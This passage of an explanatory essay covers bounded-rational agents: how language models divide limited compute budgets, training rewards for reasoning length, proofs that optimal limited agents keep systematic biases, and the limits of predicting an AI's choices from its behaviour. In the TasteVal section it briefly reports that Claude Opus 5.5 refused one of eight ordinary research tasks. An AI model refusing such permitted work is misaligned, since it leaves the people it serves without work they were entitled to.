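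The researchers also ran every problem separately, five times at each of five budget levels, and used the results to work out which division of the shared budget would have produced the most correct answers. This hindsight allocation beat the model's own performance in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Without tools, the average difference was 1.16 correct answers out of six.

Much of that difference may be unavoidable. The hindsight allocation starts with the success rate for every problem, while a model has to use part of its budget to find out which problems it can solve. Suppose two problems look alike, only one is solvable, and the budget covers one attempt. The hindsight allocation always includes the solvable one and scores 1. No real method can average more than 0.5, so half a point of the difference is unavoidable.

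The optimizer's curse inflates the hindsight score further, because the allocation selects from success rates based on only five runs each. If a problem's true success rate is 40% at all five budget levels, the highest of the five observed rates will average 65%. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the limited budget prevents the allocation from always using the level with the highest rate. The score could also understate what is achievable, because the five fixed levels may exclude a better division of the budget.

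The published definition also conflicts with some of the scores. It sets the lowest level at 5% of a model's normal use, so a budget of 20% could cover at most four problems. Yet three of the hindsight scores without tools exceed four at that budget, and the highest is 4.30. Either Wang and colleagues scaled the levels for single problems differently or these scores are too high.

A simpler comparison gives each problem a sixth of the budget. At the larger budget without tools, equal shares beat three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, but four according to its results section. This comparison makes equal shares look better than they are, because it counts a problem as solved if any of its 25 runs succeeded within its share. A model that solves a problem within its share in one run out of ten has a 93% chance of doing so at least once in 25 runs.

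The best evidence of avoidable loss comes from rules that a model can follow. Wang and colleagues tested two such rules on a model with tools and the smaller budget. The first required the model to attempt every problem once before taking a second step on any of them. The second added a limit on rechecking unchanged answers. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of six.

| Model and subject | Own allocation | Try each problem first | Same, with limited rechecking | Hindsight |
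|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming | 2.60 | 4.10 | 3.86 | 4.90 |
| GLM-5.2, programming | 2.02 | 2.92 | 2.66 | 3.90 |
| Hy-3, programming | 1.00 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 3.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.56 | 4.90 | 5.28 |
| GLM-5.2, mathematics | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| Hy-3, mathematics | 1.80 | 1.64 | 1.58 | 3.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, abstract reasoning | 4.36 | 4.32 | 4.72 | 5.06 |
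| GLM-5.2, abstract reasoning | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Hy-3, abstract reasoning | 1.22 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 3.14 |

In programming, trying each problem first recovered between 28% and 65% of the gap to the hindsight score, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable. In other domains, the rules sometimes made results worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that a first attempt is more informative in programming because running the code shows how close it is to working. A short attempt at a mathematics problem may use up budget without revealing whether more effort would help.

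With the smaller budget, four of the six models most often missed a problem in the hindsight selection because they had spent the budget on other problems. With the larger budget, four models most often missed one because they stopped after partial progress. Without tools, accuracy was always lower on the sixth problem than on the first, although the order was random. A model that could recognise the easy problems would start with them wherever they appeared.

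### Choosing which experiments to run

Newer models have done better at using limited computing time for experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data. Each model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out the work for all of them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

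Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much of this computing time each participant needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but the result was practically the same when they scored everyone on the other seven. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including the expert's pay.

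This does not contradict the results from R³-Bench. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with people, who may be far from optimal, whereas Wang and colleagues compared each model with its own best results in hindsight. The models in R³-Bench were also older and had to divide a budget among unrelated problems. In *TasteVal*, models worked on one problem at a time and received a fast, reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts' level. However, the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had worked with the scores available.

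The 40-hour limit also excluded the models' reasoning, so the main result does not show whether they thought for the right length of time. In a separate test, Opus 5.0 had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current experiment finished first. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the confidence interval ran from a 14% fall to a 118% rise, and the total cost increased by 53%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how scarce processor time is compared with money.

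An agent that can predict an experiment's result may not need to run it, just as a computation has no value if the agent already knows what it will choose. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from repeating the previous score and the smallest error that random variation allows. But models were worse than human experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest human participants first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which makes it easier to mistake luck for progress.

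### Training models to weigh the cost of thinking

Developers can also build the cost of thinking into training. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method that De Sabbata and colleagues introduced in 2024 under the name Rational Metareasoning. It rewards a piece of reasoning for making the correct answer more likely and subtracts a charge for its length:

$$R = \ln\frac{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question, reasoning})}{P(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question})} - \gamma \times \text{number of tokens}$$

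Models trained this way write less on easy problems and more on hard ones. Training has already shaped how long they reason, so they don't need to calculate the value of each computation as they go. This avoids the regress just as Callaway and colleagues' learned policy does.

The table shows how long a piece of reasoning can be before the charge cancels its reward, if γ is 0.001.

| Probability of the correct answer, before → after | Reward before the charge | Break-even length (tokens) |
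|---|---|---|
| 90% → 99% | 0.10 | 95 |
| 50% → 100% | 0.69 | 693 |
| 20% → 80% | 1.39 | 1,386 |
| 0.1% → 1% | 2.30 | 2,303 |

The last row shows how this reward differs from the value of computation. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.1% to 1% earns the largest reward, although the model will still almost certainly answer wrongly. That reward is more than three times the reward for going from 50% to 100%, which makes the correct answer certain. The formula measures how much the model's beliefs improve, whereas the value of computation depends on whether better beliefs lead to a better choice. The penalty per token is also the same for every question, so a model learns to put no more effort into a question about a drug dose than into an equally difficult quiz question.

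Most such methods set a budget for one problem at a time. Wang and colleagues cite TALE and SelfBudgeter as examples, and CLEAR as an exception. CLEAR divides tokens among several queries by putting a "shadow price" on them, which in economics means the gain from one more unit of a scarce resource. If returns diminish, the best division is the one where the last token spent on each query brings the same gain, since otherwise moving a token from one query to another would improve the total. To apply this rule, CLEAR uses a separate model to estimate how much each query would benefit from more tokens. Any working system has to predict this benefit, whereas the hindsight allocation in R³-Bench was computed with it already known.

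## Whether the best possible limited agent would still make predictable errors

Even an agent that divided its computation perfectly would fall short of the ideal, because its computation is limited. Its remaining errors could be random noise or systematic bias. Livnat and Pippenger (2008) proved in *Systematic mistakes are likely in bounded optimal decision-making systems* that on almost all tasks the best possible limited decision-maker has biases.

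### Why small networks repeat their mistakes

Livnat and Pippenger call a mistake systematic if it is repeatable and predictable within a given organism and does not come from uncertainty or a lack of information. They modelled the decision-maker as a network of many simple components, much like the neurons in a brain, and limited the network's complexity. Their result holds for a wide range of complexity limits.

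Even the best possible limited agent can make predictable errors. Suppose a robot has two sensors that should agree, and must call for a check whenever exactly one is on. Both are off 70% of the time, one is on 20% of the time, and both are on 10% of the time. The robot has room for a single component, which can compute AND, OR or the opposite of either. The best choice is OR, which calls for a check when at least one sensor is on. It is right 90% of the time, compared with 70% for AND, the next best. But it calls for an unnecessary check every time both sensors are on, even though the robot has all the information it needs. With three components, the robot could avoid this mistake.

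A counting argument that goes back to Claude Shannon shows why small networks so often fail on larger tasks. University of Waterloo's *Boolean Circuits* starts by counting the possible tasks. Ten yes-or-no inputs can occur in 1,024 combinations, and each combination can call for a yes or a no, so there are 2^1,024 tasks. In a network of 50 components, each component applies one of the four operations to two signals, which can come from the ten inputs or from any of the components, and one component supplies the answer. That allows at most 50 × (4 × 60²)^50 networks, or fewer than 2^697. Each network performs one task, so together they can perform fewer than one in 10^98 of the possible tasks without error.

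On every other task, even the best of these networks gets at least one combination of inputs wrong, and because the network is fixed, it gets that combination wrong every time. Choosing at random between several networks doesn't help, since their average score cannot exceed the best one's.

The claim about "almost all tasks" is weaker than it sounds because most of the tasks counted have no pattern, so the right answer for one combination of inputs gives no clue to the answer for a similar one. Animals and robots mostly face tasks with a good deal of structure, and a small network may perform some of those perfectly. The theorem therefore does not show that a limited agent must err on any particular task, such as estimating a risk. Livnat and Pippenger conclude that violations of rationality in humans and animals are consistent with natural selection, which operates under constraints.

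### The best agent with three memory states

A more specific prediction requires a defined task and limit. Wilson (2003), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, defined both for an agent that receives evidence piece by piece and cannot store it all. The agent must judge whether a claim is true or false, and both are equally likely at the start. Each signal points to the right answer with probability ρ > ½. After each signal there is a small, fixed chance that the agent has to decide, and it earns 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.

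The agent is a finite automaton, with N memory states and a rule for moving between them when a signal arrives. It cannot count its signals or keep track of time, so its current state contains all the information it has.

Suppose an agent has three states, "false", "undecided" and "true". It starts undecided, and its signals are right two times out of three. When undecided, it should move in the direction of the signal. It is less obvious what it should do when it is in the "true" state and receives a signal against the claim. The table gives the long-run percentage of correct decisions under three rules, for this agent and for agents with more states.

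| Memory states | Always leaves an end state after a contrary signal (%) | Never leaves (%) | Leaves very rarely (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.4 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 94.1 |
| 7 | 91.3 | 88.9 | 98.5 |

Wilson proved that the last rule is best when the agent expects a long series of signals. Its success rate approaches

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\right)^{N-1}}$$

If the claim is true, the three-state agent is twice as likely to move from the undecided state to "true" as to "false". It also stays in "true" twice as long, because only contrary signals can make it leave, and these are half as common in "true" as in "false". It therefore spends four times as long in "true" as in "false", which makes it right 80% of the time. An agent that never left "true" or "false" would still be twice as likely to reach "true", but would not benefit from staying there longer. One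 that always responded to contrary signals would be undecided two-sevenths of the time and would then have to guess.

The chance of leaving has to be small, but much larger than the chance of having to decide after any given signal. Otherwise the agent would not have time to move back and forth.

When this agent is in the "true" state, it is 80% confident in the claim. That is correct for an agent that can't remember whether it has received one signal or a thousand, because the claim is true on 80% of the occasions when it is in that state. Only an observer who has counted the signals can identify the error. After a single favourable signal, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 67%, but the agent is already at 80%. After twenty in a row, an exact agent would be practically certain, and this one would still be at 80%. The agent also looks stubborn over a short period, because one signal can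 take it to "true", where it disregards nearly all contrary evidence even though the claim still has a 20% chance of being false.

If signals vary in strength, the best agent responds only to the strongest signal on each side, however many weaker ones arrive. This too is worthwhile only because the agent expects to wait a long time before deciding. An agent that will probably have to decide soon should use whatever evidence it gets.

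### How two such agents can polarise

Wilson used five memory states to show how the same evidence can move two agents' beliefs further apart. When signals are right two times out of three, the five states correspond to probabilities of about 6%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 94% that the claim is true. One agent starts at 20% and the other at 80%, and both then receive the same four signals, two against the claim and two in favour.

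| Agent | Start (%) | Against (%) | For (%) | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic with five states | 20 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Believer with five states | 80 | 50 | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| Sceptic using Bayes' rule | 20 | 11 | 20 | 33 | 20 |
| Believer using Bayes' rule | 80 | 67 | 80 | 89 | 80 |

The evidence is balanced, so exact agents end where they began. The sceptic with five states reaches an end state after the first signal and almost certainly ignores the next two. The believer has room to move down, then moves back up to the opposite end and ignores the last signal. In two of the six possible orders of these four signals, both agents become more extreme. In the other four, one does and the other returns to its starting point.

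Wilson compares this with a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They selected 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment from 151 students and gave them all the same studies of whether it deters crime. Nearly all the supporters became more convinced that it does, and the opponents became more convinced that it does not. The model produces the same pattern, but its agents read every report correctly and differ only in whether they respond to it. Lord, Ross and Lepper suggested a different process, in which people may also treat flaws in opposing studies as signs that their own view is right.

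In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) get similar biases more simply, by subtracting a small amount from the agent's utility for each piece of evidence it reads. The agent stops reading when another piece is no longer worth that loss, so later evidence has no effect. Two agents with different starting opinions can stop at different points in the same sequence of evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

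The best memory rule is different when the world can change. Halpern and colleagues also studied an agent that repeatedly chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a risky one worth 1 in good times and −1 in bad times. Times change with a probability of 0.001 per round, and the agent receives signals only while it takes the risk. A stubborn agent would keep losing long after times had turned bad, so the end states should not be sticky in this case. A simple automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4 per round, and one with two states averaged more than 0.15. Even an agent that knew about every change would average only 0.5. The automata still ignored the two weaker of the four kinds of signal.

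A bias that is optimal in a fixed environment can be a defect in a changing one, and an agent may not adjust its rule when it moves between the two. Chatterjee and Hu (2021) found that simplified ways of processing evidence can involve "rule stickiness", in which the agent ignores small differences between environments as well as information within one.

### Limits do not make an agent rational

Wilson started from the best agent under a given limit and found biases in it. But a bias does not show that an agent is doing as well as its limits allow, because worse agents have biases too. A five-state agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving an end state after each contrary signal is right 94% of the time in the long run, compared with 80% for one that never leaves. Even after 20 contrary signals in a row, the better agent has only a 2% chance of having left, so the two would be hard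 to tell apart in a short experiment.

Lieder and Griffiths use optimality more cautiously, as a method for finding out how the mind works. They start from the premise that infinitely many mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. To narrow these down, researchers specify what a mental process is for, what environment it works in, and what limits it has on time, memory or processing. They then derive the mechanism that performs best within those limits and compare its predictions with what people do. This method produced the early-stopping model of anchoring. The derivation assumes fixed limits, so researchers have to repeat it if exhaustion or development changes them enough.

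Researchers have a lot of freedom in choosing which limits to assume, and their choice can determine whether an agent counts as bounded-optimal. If a machine can run only one program, that program is automatically bounded-optimal, however bad it is. Similarly, ignoring the alarm is the warehouse robot's best program if processing the alarm uses enough resources, but the explanation is circular if the only evidence of that resource use is that the robot ignores the alarm. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, reports that Bayesian modellers have increasingly retreated from claims of optimality, partly under pressure from critics such as Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis.

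In their reply to commentaries on their article, Lieder and Griffiths welcomed the suggestion that the method should restrict which limits researchers can assume. They also said they were offering a way to study a somewhat suboptimal system, not claiming that the human mind is resource-rational. This answers the charge that they assume what they should prove, and it also means that a model's success does not by itself show that the bias it describes is justified.

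Some human errors are hard to explain by any saving of effort. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Batson gave people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God a fake news article claiming that newly discovered letters showed the New Testament's writers knew this to be false. Those who rejected the article kept their belief unchanged, but those who accepted it believed more strongly than before. Ignoring the evidence would have left their belief unchanged, and stopping early would have weakened it too little, but neither would have strengthened it. Wilson's agents don't do this either, since they polarise only when the evidence is mixed.

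A similar case occurs in perception. When people lift a 250-gram box by itself and then lift it together with two 30-gram boxes, they report that the single box felt heavier. Limited computation does not obviously explain why three boxes together would feel lighter than one of them.

Batson's believers may have been protecting something they valued more than accuracy, but this explains their behaviour by their goals instead of their limits. If researchers can change the assumed goals as freely as the assumed limits, no failed prediction will count against the theory.

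Evolution is also not guaranteed to find the best program for a limited brain. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020) proves that the adaptation problem evolution would have to solve to produce resource-rational minds is itself intractable. Evolution may still produce good programs without solving the general problem, but an animal's survival is not enough to show that its program is the best its brain could run.

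### Using the gap between model and behaviour

Fleig-Goldstein defends optimal models on different grounds, arguing that their main value lies in the discrepancies they expose. A researcher works out what an agent with certain goals would ideally do in a given environment, then looks for systematic departures from that ideal. Those departures suggest a limit, such as the resources that computation uses, which the researcher adds to the model. The revised model has a new optimum, behaviour will depart from that too, and the process repeats. Each round can provide evidence about how the mind works, even if the mind is never optimal.

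The psychologist John Anderson's original rational analysis, published in 1990, began by assuming that behaviour is optimal for the agent's goals and environment. If the behaviour, goals and environment did not fit together, Anderson revised his descriptions of them. If no revision worked, the method had no next step. Adding the agent's internal limits to the analysis gives researchers another possible explanation for the mismatch.

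Fleig-Goldstein compares this with research on gravity. Newton worked out in general terms what motion each kind of force would produce, so that astronomers could infer forces from the observed orbits. Later discrepancies themselves became evidence.

A gap between optimal and actual behaviour may point to a hidden limit, or it may show that the agent isn't doing the best it can within its limits. Astronomers faced a similar problem when planets strayed from their predicted orbits. Uranus did so because of an unknown planet, Neptune, which was found in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, some astronomers inferred another hidden planet and named it Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the discrepancy came from Newton's theory. Astronomers could test their inference by looking for the planet, and a psychologist who infers a limit from behaviour likewise needs evidence of it besides that behaviour.

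### One behaviour, several explanations

Suppose an observer sees that the warehouse robot never repairs after an alarm. A repair costs 10 and an ignored fault costs 150. The ideal agent puts the probability of a fault at 9.2%, so it would repair. At least three explanations could account for the robot's behaviour.

- The robot has a different goal. It counts an ignored fault as a loss of only 100, so it repairs only if the probability exceeds 10%.
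- The robot has inaccurate beliefs. It gives the alarm too little weight and puts the probability at 3.1%.
- The robot has a limit. Processing the alarm would cost it 0.50 a shift, more than the alarm is worth.

Observing more shifts of the same kind will not help, because all three robots behave identically in them. A robot that wants to avoid losses and always picks the best act will even behave the same, in every possible situation, as one that wants losses and always picks the worst act by its own standard. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these two, so an observer has to assume something about the agent's competence.

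Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much an observer can predict about what an AI will do when conditions change, under fairly generous assumptions. The observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise and has seen the results of every decision in one environment. The AI correctly predicts those results and chooses using an internal model of cause and effect, which the observer does not know.

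In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Whether a patient's blood pressure is high or low also affects recovery, and the AI has learned exactly how often patients recover with each treatment at each blood pressure. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Two internal models fit the earlier data equally well but give different predictions for the new patients.

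| | Recovery with treatment 0 (%) | Recovery with treatment 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients, both models | 40 | 60 |
| New patients, first model | 20 | 80 |
| New patients, second model | 80 | 40 |

An AI with the first model will choose treatment 1, and an AI with the second will choose treatment 0. The models can differ because 60% of the earlier patients had the other blood pressure, and the data do not show how the drug would have changed their recovery.

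### Predicting an AI that only roughly maximises

Bellot and colleagues proved exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Let z be the new condition, here the fixed blood pressure. For an AI with no further information about the patient, and an outcome that is either recovery or not, the observer can rule out treatment d* if there is another treatment d for which

$$P_d(z,\ \text{recovery}) + P_{d^*}(z,\ \text{no recovery}) - 1 > \lambda$$

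Both probabilities come from the earlier data. λ is how much better an alternative has to be before an approximate maximiser reliably rejects the worse option, and it is 0 for an AI that maximises exactly.

The left side is the smallest advantage d could have under any model that fits the data. In the worst case for d, none of the patients who lacked condition z would recover if they had it and received d, while all of them would recover with d*. Treatment d then cures only the patients who had z and recovered with it, and d* fails only those who had z and did not recover.

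In the medical example, the left side is −0.4 for ruling out treatment 0 and −0.8 for ruling out treatment 1, so the observer can rule out neither. Suppose instead that 90% of earlier patients already had the relevant blood pressure. Suppose also that 80% of all patients given treatment 1 had it and recovered, while 50% of those given treatment 0 had it and did not recover. The smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 is then 0.8 + 0.5 − 1, or 0.3. The observer can predict that an exact maximiser will reject treatment 0, as will an approximate maximiser whose λ is below 0.3. If λ is 0.4, the observer cannot predict the choice.

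If the treatment doesn't affect whether patients have condition z, neither probability in the formula can exceed the share of earlier patients who had it. So the observer needs more than half of those patients to have had z if the agent is an exact maximiser, and more than 60% if λ is 0.2. An agent's behaviour in ordinary conditions is therefore little help in predicting what it will do in rare ones. Similarly, little in KataGo's games against ordinary opponents suggested how it would play against rings.

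Other relaxations also weaken the predictions. If the AI's beliefs about the earlier patients can be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the two figures in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official one in at least 90% of recoveries, the figures are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, they can never rule out any decision. Data from several environments make predictions more precise.

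The parameter λ describes only one kind of limit, a failure to distinguish options of similar value. It doesn't cover an agent that confidently misjudges a situation, because the comparison uses the agent's own model. The theorem also takes λ as given, so the observer still has to find out how approximate the AI's choices are.

### Testing a claim of resource-rationality

A claim that an agent is resource-rational becomes testable when it predicts how the agent's behaviour will change with its costs or limits. The table lists such predictions for the three explanations of why the robot ignores its alarm. One test lowers the price of a repair from 10 to 6. The other keeps the price at 10 but installs a faster chip, which reduces the cost of processing the alarm to 0.10 a shift.

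| Explanation | Original conditions | Cheaper repairs | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different goal | ignores alarm | repairs | ignores alarm |
| Inaccurate beliefs | ignores alarm | ignores alarm | ignores alarm |
| Costly processing | ignores alarm | repairs | repairs |

Together, the two tests distinguish all three explanations. A robot whose alarm is disconnected would also match the second row. But if the price of a repair fell to 4, a robot that puts the probability of a fault at 3.1% would start repairing, while the disconnected one would not.

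Only the faster chip tests the limit directly, and the test works because an engineer can measure the robot's processing demands without looking at its decisions. Such measurements are harder to make in people. The bus experiment on anchoring varied the penalties for time and error, so its results could have contradicted its model, but it did not measure how long a single mental step takes. The planning experiment with the spider's web likewise had no independent measure of how much effort a click took.

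*Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* (2025) reports a study of a task simple enough for the researchers to calculate what an optimal, a bounded-optimal and a suboptimal strategy would each do. People combined two strategies, working through a hierarchy of if–then steps and going back to consider alternatives when necessary. The researchers then ran separate experiments on the limits that might make this combination sensible. In one, people performed worse when they had to process things in parallel, as expected if people divide a problem into steps because they cannot work on all of it at once.

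Including a suboptimal strategy in the comparison matters as much as measuring the limit. A bounded-optimal model tested only against the ideal agent will nearly always win, because almost any model with a limit fits human errors better than one without. The harder test is against a program that has the same limits but uses its resources badly, like the five-state agent that never leaves its end states. To tell that agent from the best one, an experimenter would have to supply contrary evidence until the best agent could be expected to leave its end state. If the best agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving after each contrary signal, it takes about 700 signals to have an even chance of seeing it leave.
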